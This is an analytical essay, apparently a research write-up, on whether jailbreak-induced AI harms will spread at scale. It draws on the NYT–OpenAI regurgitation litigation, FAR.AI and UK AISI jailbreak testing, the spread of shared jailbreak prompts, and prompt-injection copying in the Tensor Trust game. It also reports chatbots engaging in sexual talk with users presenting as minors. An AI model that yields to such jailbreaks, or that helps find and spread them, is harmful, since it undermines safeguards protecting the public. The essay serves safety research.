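# Whether Harms That AI Produces Only When a Human Induces Them Will Be Repeated at Scale

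## The argument and its terms

A human-induced harm is a harm that an AI system produces only when a person deliberately gets it to, rather than in ordinary use or of its own accord. The term covers a chatbot that explains how to make a poison after someone has worked on it to do so, but not one that gives a patient bad advice in answer to an honest question. Researchers, journalists and litigants have demonstrated many human-induced harms, and developers often answer that the demonstration took a contrived prompt which hardly anyone would type. The counterargument, which comes from computer security, is that once one person has worked out how to induce a harm, others can copy the method with little effort, so a rare harm may become common. The dispute affects whether governments and companies can rely on controls over the people who use AI systems or have to limit what the systems can do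 for anyone.

### The contrived-prompt reply

OpenAI gave a well-documented version of the reply in early 2024. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, submitting as evidence near-verbatim copies of Times articles that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had produced, a behaviour called regurgitation. In *OpenAI and journalism*, published on 8 January, OpenAI (2024) called regurgitation "a rare bug" and surmised that the Times had "intentionally manipulated prompts" to obtain it. Its lawyers went further in their February motion to dismiss the suit, alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts". The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reprinted the passage in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). The Times answered in March that it had needed only the opening words or sentences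 of an article, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page with entries as late as 30 October 2026, still describes the newspaper's prompting as "not how people use ChatGPT".

Meta gave much the same reply in April 2025, about a more serious harm. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) drew on hundreds of test conversations that reporters held with the company's chatbots, and found that the bots would engage in sexual talk even with users who presented themselves as minors. A Meta spokesman called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who spend hours manipulating the product. A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the system would break its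 rules "within a few prompts".

The reply conflates the question of who is to blame with the question of how often the harm will occur. The blame may lie with the person who typed the prompt, the company that built the system, or both. Whether the prompt was contrived clearly matters to blame, since a person who works to extract something harmful is more responsible than one who stumbles on it. It matters much less to frequency. Contrivance makes the harm rare only if each new person has to repeat the work, and a prompt that took ten thousand attempts to find may work on the first attempt for anyone who pastes it.

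The Times litigation shows how separate the two questions can be. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the publishers pursue claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. In August 2026 he dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to such infringement. The newspapers had given up those claims after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) explains. A precedent about an internet provider therefore removed a large part of the blame question without anyone having to establish how many users had copied anything.

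The evidence on frequency came from a separate source, a set of about 20 million ChatGPT conversation logs that the publishers had obtained an order for. Notebookcheck reported in January 2026 that they wanted the logs to show that the copying happens regularly and without manipulation. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim cases in that sample, or 0.00012%. It says that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and that the longest passage anyone identified was 43 words. Experts for three of the plaintiffs then tried to force regurgitation with more than 250 million prompts, partly on models that the public cannot use, and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works.

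These figures come from one party, and the other side disputes the record behind them. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. A low rate can also result from a working safeguard as easily as from a lack of interest. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports an order for 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against regurgitation. The judge had not ruled on the motions for summary judgment by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

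Even a low rate can produce many cases. OpenAI says it has over a billion weekly users. If each of them held one conversation a week, a rate of 0.00012% would produce about 1,200 regurgitations a week, so the harm would not be "hypothetical". But 1,200 snippets of at most a few dozen words are a very small harm, and on the evidence so far, OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare in ordinary use looks right. That is not a reason to expect that a harm many people badly want to induce will also be rare.

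### Methods, jailbreaks and two kinds of scale

A method, as the term is used here, is whatever a person must know or have to induce the harm again, and it can spread from one person to another. It may be a prompt, a script, a modified model or a paid service. The definition is deliberately broad because someone who buys access to a service has copied the discovery just as someone who pastes a prompt has, even if they don't understand how it works.

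Some AI systems produce harmful output when a user simply asks for it, as xAI's chatbot Grok did with sexualised images of real people. The harm is still human-induced, because a person has to want it and ask for it. Other systems have safeguards, measures that stop them from giving harmful help they could otherwise give. A developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, or may add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

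The same harm can need a jailbreak on one system and none on another. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes an experiment from January 2026 in which Stanford researchers tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel with no jailbreak, at a cost of $2.44. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% of it, but only after 258 jailbreak attempts, and the researchers paid between $55 and $135 a book. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped near 4% after 5,179 attempts. Safeguards evidently made extraction more expensive, and on GPT-4.1 they more or less prevented it. However, these figures don't cover what a second person would spend using a prompt already known to work, and the case for repetition at scale depends far more on that amount than on the cost of finding the prompt.

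Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Breadth does not determine how widely a jailbreak spreads. A million people can copy a narrow jailbreak if it unlocks the one thing they want, and a universal jailbreak may never harm anyone if its finder keeps it private.

A harm can reach scale when many actors each use a method a few times, or when one actor automates it and runs it continuously. The publishers' experts, with their 250 million prompts, were a few people using a lot of software. A company can stop all of a heavy user's output by banning him, at least until he opens another account, but it has no heavy user to ban when a hundred thousand people each ask once.

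### Class breaks

The idea that one discovery can serve everybody is older than chatbots. In *Class Breaks*, an essay he wrote for the website Edge and reposted in January 2017, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a class break as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems instead of a single one. His example is the door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one does not guarantee success with the next, even of the same design. With electronic hotel locks, an attacker who finds a flaw in the design can make a key card that opens every door, and if he publishes his software, anyone else can do the same. Schneier's account includes both kinds of scale, since the attacker can automate the attack so that it runs while he sleeps and can pass the ability on to people who lack his skill.

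Schneier compares the change to the difference, familiar to insurers, between burglaries or house fires, which strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, and floods, which strike all of them or none. He points out that the comparison is limited because attackers, unlike floods, study the defences. They look for class breaks and exploit any they find until somebody repairs the flaw.

A reader called PJ commented under the essay that class breaks are not unique to computers, since padlocks as a class also share a weakness. He added that someone still has to break padlocks one at a time, and that automation makes the computer case worse. This correction is useful because a shared flaw makes a harm common only if exploiting it takes little effort each time.

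Chatbots meet the first of those conditions rather well. Millions of people use the same few models, so a prompt that works from one account will probably work from another. The effort needed for each use varies more. Schneier's key card opens every door at every try, while a method for inducing harm from a language model may succeed on some requests and fail on most. The publishers' experts found this when their automated prompting failed on more than 97% of the works. A jailbreak is therefore a class break to a degree, which should be measured.

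### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting repetition at scale, and for drawing a policy conclusion from it, has the following form.

1. Someone will find a method of inducing the harm.
2. Other people can use the method without the finder's skill.
3. The method keeps working long enough for them to do so.
4. Enough people want the harm, and use the method to get it.
5. Their use adds harm that they could not otherwise have done.
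6. Controls on individual users cannot keep pace.

Therefore only limits on the capability itself will hold down the total.

The fifth premise concerns what specialists call uplift: how much more harm a person can do with the system than with the other means open to them. With that term in hand, the quantities behind the premises fit into a rough formula for the total harm that one method causes:

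$$H \approx N \times r \times T \times u$$

Here *N* is the number of people who use the method, *r* is how many times a day each of them succeeds with it, *T* is the number of days it works, and *u* is the average uplift per success, in whatever unit measures the harm. A thousand people who each succeed once a day for ten days produce 10,000 instances, as does one person whose script succeeds a thousand times a day for ten days. The first premise is that a method exists, the second and fourth are that *N* or *r* will be large, the third is that *T* will be large, and the fifth is that *u* is well above zero. Because the terms multiply, a critic needs to show only that one of them is close to zero.

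OpenAI said in January 2024 that the regurgitated articles were years old and had already spread to other websites. If so, readers had easier ways to get them, so the uplift from regurgitation is tiny and few people have any reason to copy the method of inducing it. OpenAI makes a separate argument about contrived prompts in its September 2026 memorandum, which describes its own expert's adversarial techniques as ones "no ordinary user would conceive of, let alone deploy". But only one person has to conceive of a technique for others to use it. Whether ordinary users deploy it depends on how easily they can get hold of it and what they stand to gain, and the difficulty of discovering it is little evidence of either.

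### Three kinds of control

The sixth premise and the conclusion refer to different kinds of control, which photocopiers can illustrate. A print shop may let only registered customers use its colour copier and may bar anyone it has caught misusing it. This is a per-actor control, a measure that depends on who the user is or what the user has done. For AI systems, per-actor controls include identity checks, vetted access, rate limits and bans. The shop may instead own a copier that detects banknotes and refuses to copy them for any user. This is a request-level safeguard, a refusal or classifier that the developer applies to every user alike and that blocks the request without removing the capability from the system. Or the shop may own only a black-and-white copier, which cannot produce a passable colour banknote for anyone. This is a capability limit, a measure that leaves the system unable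 to do the harmful thing for any user or keeps a capable system from being released at all. A developer can also withdraw a system after release, as in the 2026 recall of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI's January 2024 post covers all three for the single harm of regurgitation. The company says it takes measures to limit memorisation in its models, which is a capability limit so far as it succeeds, and to prevent regurgitation in their output, which is a request-level safeguard. It also says that manipulating the models into regurgitating violates its terms of use. That rule becomes a per-actor control once the company enforces it against particular accounts. Meta's main remedy in 2025, barring accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its flagship bot, was a per-actor control from the start. The Journal's later tests showed a weakness in it, since the bot often still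 engaged in such role-play with users who merely said they were under age.

Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. Anyone can download such a model, run it and alter its parameters, and the developer cannot recall or patch the copies. The developer also has no accounts to ban, and users can remove the safeguards that came with the model, so any lasting control has to be in place before release.

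Request-level safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, are neither per-actor controls nor capability limits, because they do not control individual users or remove the capability. This leaves a gap in the argument as people usually put it. The sixth premise concerns per-actor controls, and even if it is true, it does not follow that only capability limits remain. The first three premises have to close the gap by claiming that someone will get past the safeguard, that others will follow, and that the developer will not repair it in time. A developer could therefore concede that it will never be able to police its users one by one and still reject the conclusion, provided that it can find and block each method before many people have used it.

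## Whether someone will find a method

The first premise is that someone will find a method of inducing the harm. For most systems, this is probably the most likely of the six premises to be true, because it requires only one success among everyone who tries. But the usual argument for it, that a large enough crowd always finds a way, implies that every safeguard will fail soon after release. Test results from 2025 and 2026 vary far too much between models and between subjects to support that.

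### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that *n* people search independently and that each has the same probability *p* of finding a method. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each searcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a method, the probability *P* that at least one succeeds is 63% with 10,000 searchers and 99.3% with 50,000. When each searcher's chance *p* is small, *P* for *n* searchers is close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of finds. OpenAI has a billion weekly users, so there would be 50,000 searchers if one in 20,000 users looked for a method.

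The arithmetic is correct for independent searchers, but real searchers read the same forums and try the same ideas, so a repair that stops one of them tends to stop the others. Uncertainty about the model has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness people can find, and that each searcher has one chance in 5,000 of finding it if it exists. Each searcher's overall chance is still one in 10,000, but the probability that anyone finds a weakness cannot exceed 50%, however many people search.

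Differences in skill have the opposite effect. If the 50,000 searchers consist of ten experts with a 50% chance each and 49,990 people with no chance, the average is again one in 10,000, but the probability that at least one person finds a method rises slightly, to 99.9%. The number of people who use a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to the probability of discovery, and the number of skilled people trying to break it is a better one.

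The value of *p* also depends on the model and the subject. It is zero if the model lacks the capability, because bypassing a refusal does not add capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in cybersecurity tests. If those tests measured the model's ability correctly, no jailbreak of Sol could have produced such an attack, however many people tried to find one that did. A later model with the capability would need a new estimate of *p*.

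### What a systematic search costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure how hard it is to find a working jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes tests that its team ran in the summer of 2026 on the flagship models of four companies. The team combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Software drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) chose the other 500.

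The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The team tried every candidate jailbreak on a small sample of requests from each subject, dropped those that failed on more than half, and tested the rest on all 72 requests for that subject. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. Breadth matters because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, as UK government researcher Xander Davies explains in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Someone who has to find a new jailbreak for every question will make slow progress.

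| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a find by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor of $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated floor of $14,200 |

These results largely settle the first premise for Grok and Gemini. The at-least-one formula applies whether one person tries repeatedly or many people try once each. If 6.3% of random combinations work on Grok, an attacker who picks them at random has a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 46 tries. On Gemini, where 1.8% work, it takes about 165 tries. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also reports that the average cost on Grok fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone, and that a person could find the building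 blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching online.

The average costs divide the team's spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, but an attacker may need only one. The first can cost more than the average, especially when many of the jailbreaks are variants of a single idea. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests candidates cheaply, discards the poor ones and stops at the first that holds up. For four of the five subjects, this cost is $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. For biology, where they found no universal jailbreak on either model, they give only a minimum of $14,200. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better evidence of how the models compare than of what a criminal would pay.

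The $14,200 floor is a different sort of number because it comes from a search that found nothing. Zero finds in 1,000 tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and the floor is the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that rare. A longer search that also failed would have produced a higher floor. The pool may contain no universal jailbreak for these models, in which case no amount of spending on this kind of search would find one.

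The subject made a large difference even on the weak models. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four. The expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on the later Grok 4.5, although they worked at least as often as before in the other four subjects. A single value of *p* for "Grok" would hide these differences between versions and subjects.

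The counts are probably too low. When the team checked its automated scoring against human judgements on 600 responses, the software had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The team did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone, so the results are evidence about whether people can find a method but provide little evidence about uplift.

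A more serious limitation for the two models that withstood the test is that the team left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts. Such attacks require more resources but, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge, can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also describes the test as a minimum standard and deliberately not the hardest possible.

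### What expert testers find

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in both. The results are compatible because UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks as they went, and OpenAI fixed what they reported. But they show that when one kind of search finds no jailbreak, that is only weak evidence that another kind would also find none.

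By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort they took varied widely. The report compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first model, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

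That second model shows what a well-funded defence can do on the subject where companies have tried hardest. On other subjects, UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily, even on the same model, because some safeguards cover only one category of request. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were among the quickest to break, because users can easily remove their safeguards.

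More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI analysed results from a public competition in which people attacked a range of models, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. Developers can therefore lower *p* if they choose to, but *p* will not fall just because models become more capable.

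The pattern continued in February 2026, when UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attack is one of the adaptive methods that FAR.AI excluded as too costly to run at scale. That spring, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The work took six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

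OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6 Sol more thoroughly. It spent over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with the blocking switched off, to see whether the jailbreak damaged the model's abilities. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the blocking on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after further repairs.

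Even so, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks on Sol in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch. UK AISI told the company it expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI replies that the testers had help that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the company's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This is a fair point, and it means that "within hours" is not an estimate of how long an outsider would need. But the access only helped the testers find jailbreaks that already existed, and an attacker who later learned of one would presumably not need the same access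 to use it. OpenAI itself concedes in its system card that it is "likely that some such jailbreaks will exist for any model".

Almost all the evidence on models released since September 2026 comes from their developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release that month, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests before any classifier intervenes, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated searches. Progress against old jailbreaks is weak evidence about how likely someone is to find a new one. As of 25 November 2026, UK AISI's list of publications included no jailbreak tests of the safeguards on any model released since September.

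### High cost and few finders

Even if some jailbreak exists for nearly every model, a developer can argue that few people will find one if the search is difficult enough. OpenAI says it aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort". The standard reply is that one finder is enough. Which side is right depends on the quantity *np*.

The 50,000 searchers with one chance in 10,000 each should expect five finds between them, and the probability of at least one is 99.3%. Suppose the developer makes discovery forty times harder, the improvement UK AISI measured between its two models, and each searcher's chance falls in proportion. The searchers should then expect an eighth of a find, and the probability of at least one drops to about 12%. If they had started with 500 expected finds, the same improvement would leave 12.5, and at least one find would remain all but certain. A large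 increase in difficulty can therefore nearly prevent discovery or make no practical difference, depending on how much skilled effort people were already putting into the search.

Nobody has measured that effort, but money is unlikely to be what holds searchers back. Many criminal groups and states can afford FAR.AI's floor of $14,200, and an attacker whom one model refuses may be able to try another that is cheaper to attack. The combination of expertise, patience and a wish to cause the particular harm seems scarcer. Very few people both know how to defeat the strongest safeguards and want to build a biological weapon, but far more want help with ordinary computer crime, and some of them already have the technical skills.

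The reply that one finder is enough also assumes that the finder will automate the jailbreak, sell it or pass it on. Someone who uses it only for his own project and tells nobody satisfies the first premise but causes harm only once or several times.

### Who finds it first

A discovery does no harm if the finder reports it and the developer fixes the flaw before anyone else finds it. Developers try to make this happen by giving friendly testers early access. Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, more than a month before OpenAI published the model's system card, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. UK AISI also had its own rounds of testing. During this period the public cannot use the model, so hostile searchers cannot search it for flaws unless they get access another way.

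However, the head start has to cover every weakness. Suppose that friendly searchers do 90% of all the searching and that a model has ten separate weaknesses, all equally hard to find. The friendly searchers have a 0.9 probability of finding any given weakness first, so the probability that they find all ten first is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In this simplified case, there is about a 65% chance that a hostile searcher finds at least one weakness first.

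It therefore matters how many separate weaknesses a model has, and the evidence is mixed. UK AISI's repeated success against Sol suggests there is usually more than one. FAR.AI's results suggest there are far fewer than the raw counts imply. Its expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, and the combinations of model and subject that were weakest against his attacks were also weakest against random ones (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness. If that holds generally, repairing a few underlying flaws could disable hundreds of jailbreaks at once, and the friendly side's odds would be considerably better than 35%.

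After release, developers depend on outsiders choosing to report jailbreaks. From April to July 2026, OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, the programme covered a single product, and participants had to apply or be invited and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Such terms keep dangerous details from spreading, but they also exclude most of the people who might happen to find a jailbreak.

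Those people have reasons to keep quiet. Barton-Cooper's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws partly on his own attempts to report jailbreaks. Reporting channels differ from company to company, and the companies assess reports privately and have an incentive to play down their severity. Probing a model for harmful output also violates the developers' usage policies, and the legal protections companies give people who report ordinary software flaws may not clearly apply. A flaw can therefore stay unrepaired even when a well-meaning researcher finds it first.

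Other people who find methods publish them. FAR.AI drew most of its 67 techniques from papers, repositories and forums, where people who had worked them out or heard about them had posted them publicly.

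## Whether other people can copy the method, and who does

The second premise requires that strangers be able to use a published method without the finder's skill. This is plainly true of many methods. Anyone who can copy and paste can reuse a prompt, and anyone who can pay can use a service. There is much less evidence that easy copying draws in many people who would otherwise have done nothing, though proponents of the argument often assume it does. In the best-documented case, an online game, people who were already attacking did most of the copying.

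### What passes from one person to another

How much skill a copier needs depends on what the finder hands over.

| What the copier gets | What the copier must be able to do | Whether the copier can pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| A text to paste | Find the text, paste it and add a request | Yes, at no cost |
| A skill | Learn by practice to write new jailbreaks | Yes, but teaching takes time |
| A modified open-weight model | Download the model and run it on suitable hardware | Yes, by sharing the file |
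| A service | Pay or log in, then type a request | Only by recommending the seller |

A jailbreak that is only text takes the least skill to copy, provided that it works on the copier's request. A narrow jailbreak may need rewriting for each new request, so the copier would still need some skill. A universal jailbreak avoids most of that rewriting. Someone who obtained one of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with the software to apply it, would not need to know why it worked.

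Writing jailbreaks is also a skill, and people do learn it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners describe learning it by doing and by sharing, and user studies showing that people with limited technical background can learn to write effective jailbreaks. But teaching is slow, and the second premise is close to false for a method that consists entirely of skill. This matters most for the best-defended models, whose known jailbreaks came largely from experts, although even there a novice may need much less skill to use a finished jailbreak than an expert needed to write it.

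One person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and post the altered copy. Anyone who downloads it needs to know how to run a model, but not how to remove the safeguards. Hardware is an obstacle with the largest models, though people can rent it or pay someone else to run the model.

Buyers of a service need to learn almost nothing, but selling the method as a service also limits how it spreads. Anyone who copies a prompt can post it elsewhere and may become a new source. A buyer usually doesn't know the method, so they can only refer others to the seller. If the seller stops, all the buyers lose access at once.

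### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

The early history of ChatGPT provides the fullest record of how prompts spread when people copy them. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The models they targeted are long out of date, so the jailbreaks' success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern of sharing remains more relevant.

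The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most of the people involved were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Shen and colleagues then sorted the prompts by similar wording into 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups were small, with fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven sources and 24 accounts over 208 days. The researchers suggest that the larger groups spread further and lasted longer because users pass on what works and let the rest disappear. If so, the limited spread of the typical jailbreak is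 little comfort, because the ones that do spread are disproportionately the ones that work.

In most of the successful groups, a prompt appeared first on Reddit or Discord and later on other platforms. It usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after it first appeared. From September 2023, websites became the main place for sharing and supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts in the following months. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak and a model together there as a kind of service, so visitors no longer had to handle the prompt themselves. The older forums served more to advertise these services.

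The researchers tried five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred its models from answering. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the most effective one. The best results on Google's PaLM 2 and three open-weight models ranged from 91% to 97%, although the prompts had originally targeted ChatGPT. The researchers had copied the prompts from other people, so these results show that jailbreaks can work for someone who didn't write them. Databricks' open-weight model Dolly answered 85.7% of the questions even without a jailbreak. Some of the questions were on subjects as mild as legal and financial advice, so a high rate of answers does not imply a high rate of serious harm.

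These data show that copying was easy, but not how many people did it. Shen and colleagues counted accounts that posted jailbreaks, and most people who use a jailbreak presumably never post one. The Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months, which gives some idea of the audience, but nobody knows how many of those members used a jailbreak or what they asked for.

### Who copies a working attack

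Chen and colleagues could observe who used an attack as well as who had it, because they studied a game whose software recorded every attack. In Tensor Trust, which researchers released in 2023, each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model. Other players submit text meant to make the model grant them access. This is prompt injection, an attack in which someone's input leads a model to set aside its instructions. A successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the victim's balance. The victim can then open an attack history and read the full text of the attack, the model's reply and the amount lost. The designers built the history to help players repair their defences, but they also expected players to copy attacks from it.

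The records cover 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024, including players' tests on their own accounts. In these records, 3,244 players attacked others. Very active players both receive and make more attacks, so a simple count of how often players reused texts they had received would mislead. Chen and colleagues therefore compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Each time a player received an attack text for the first time, the researchers picked up to five texts that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. The player had not used any of these matched texts and did not receive them in the next two weeks. The researchers then checked which texts the player used against someone else within seven days.

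Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, but used 0.03% of the matched texts. The gap was still 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points after adjusting for each text's popularity and for differences between texts. Copying took little time or effort. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within the first day. In 64% of all reuses, they repeated the received text character for character.

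The ratio of more than 300 to 1 overstates how much success encourages copying. Players had little chance to see a text that nobody had sent them, and could hardly reproduce it otherwise. The matched texts also included many that had failed elsewhere. A better test is to compare the successful attacks with those that players received and fended off, of which they reused 0.72%. On these raw figures, players were about 14 times as likely to reuse a text if it had worked against them. They also rarely reused attacks that only appeared to work. When the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, the game counted the attack as a failure, and players reused only 1.0% of such attacks.

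Knowing that a method works seems to matter almost as much as having it. The victims in Tensor Trust had proof that the method worked, which readers of a forum lack. Shen and colleagues noticed that comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked, and one of the websites they studied let users vote on it. Such votes give readers an easy substitute for the proof that a victim gets, and they probably make copying more common.

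Chen and colleagues also examined the successful hijacks, the attacks that made the model grant access directly. Attackers had received the text before first using it in 8.9% of all the attacks in this analysis, but in 23.2% of the successful hijacks. These copied texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, against 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to submit, because copiers mostly chose texts that had already worked for someone. The 23.2% share overstates the contribution of copying, since the copiers would otherwise have tried something else. If their copied attacks had succeeded only as often as original ones, the total number of hijacks would have fallen by about 17%, which is a crude but closer estimate of that contribution.

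The players who reused attacks were mostly those already attacking. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack made against them if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Among players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Receiving a successful attack affected which text players used if they attacked, but it did not make them more likely to attack in the following week. Of the 3,244 attackers, only six used a text they had received in their first attack.

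In terms of the formula for total harm, copying in Tensor Trust raised *r*, each attacker's rate of success, but barely changed *N*, the number of attackers. This supports the second premise as worded, because players could use attacks they had not devised. It does not support the idea that most people are harmless until someone gives them a method.

The game differs from chatbot misuse in ways that could make copying either more or less common. It rewards attacks and attaches no guilt or legal risk to them, so players had less reason to hold back than someone who wants to make abusive images or malware. But anyone inclined to attack could do so from the first day without a borrowed text, which may be why so few began with one. A person who wants a forbidden answer from a well-defended chatbot may get nowhere until a working method turns up. Attacks also spread in the game by a route that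 chatbot misuse lacks, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot reveals the prompt to the company that runs it, not to another potential attacker.

The researchers did not assign attacks to players at random, and they could not see whether a player had opened the history. When they left out pairs in which each player had attacked the other at least five times, the 8.8-point gap shrank to 5.4 points. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, all from 2023. Prompt injection also differs from misuse, because it makes a model break the instructions of whoever set it up, whereas misuse uses the model to harm a third party. The 10.0% figure is therefore good evidence that people will reuse a text that has already worked within hours, but a poor estimate of how many users of a modern chatbot would do the same.

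### Makers, sellers and users

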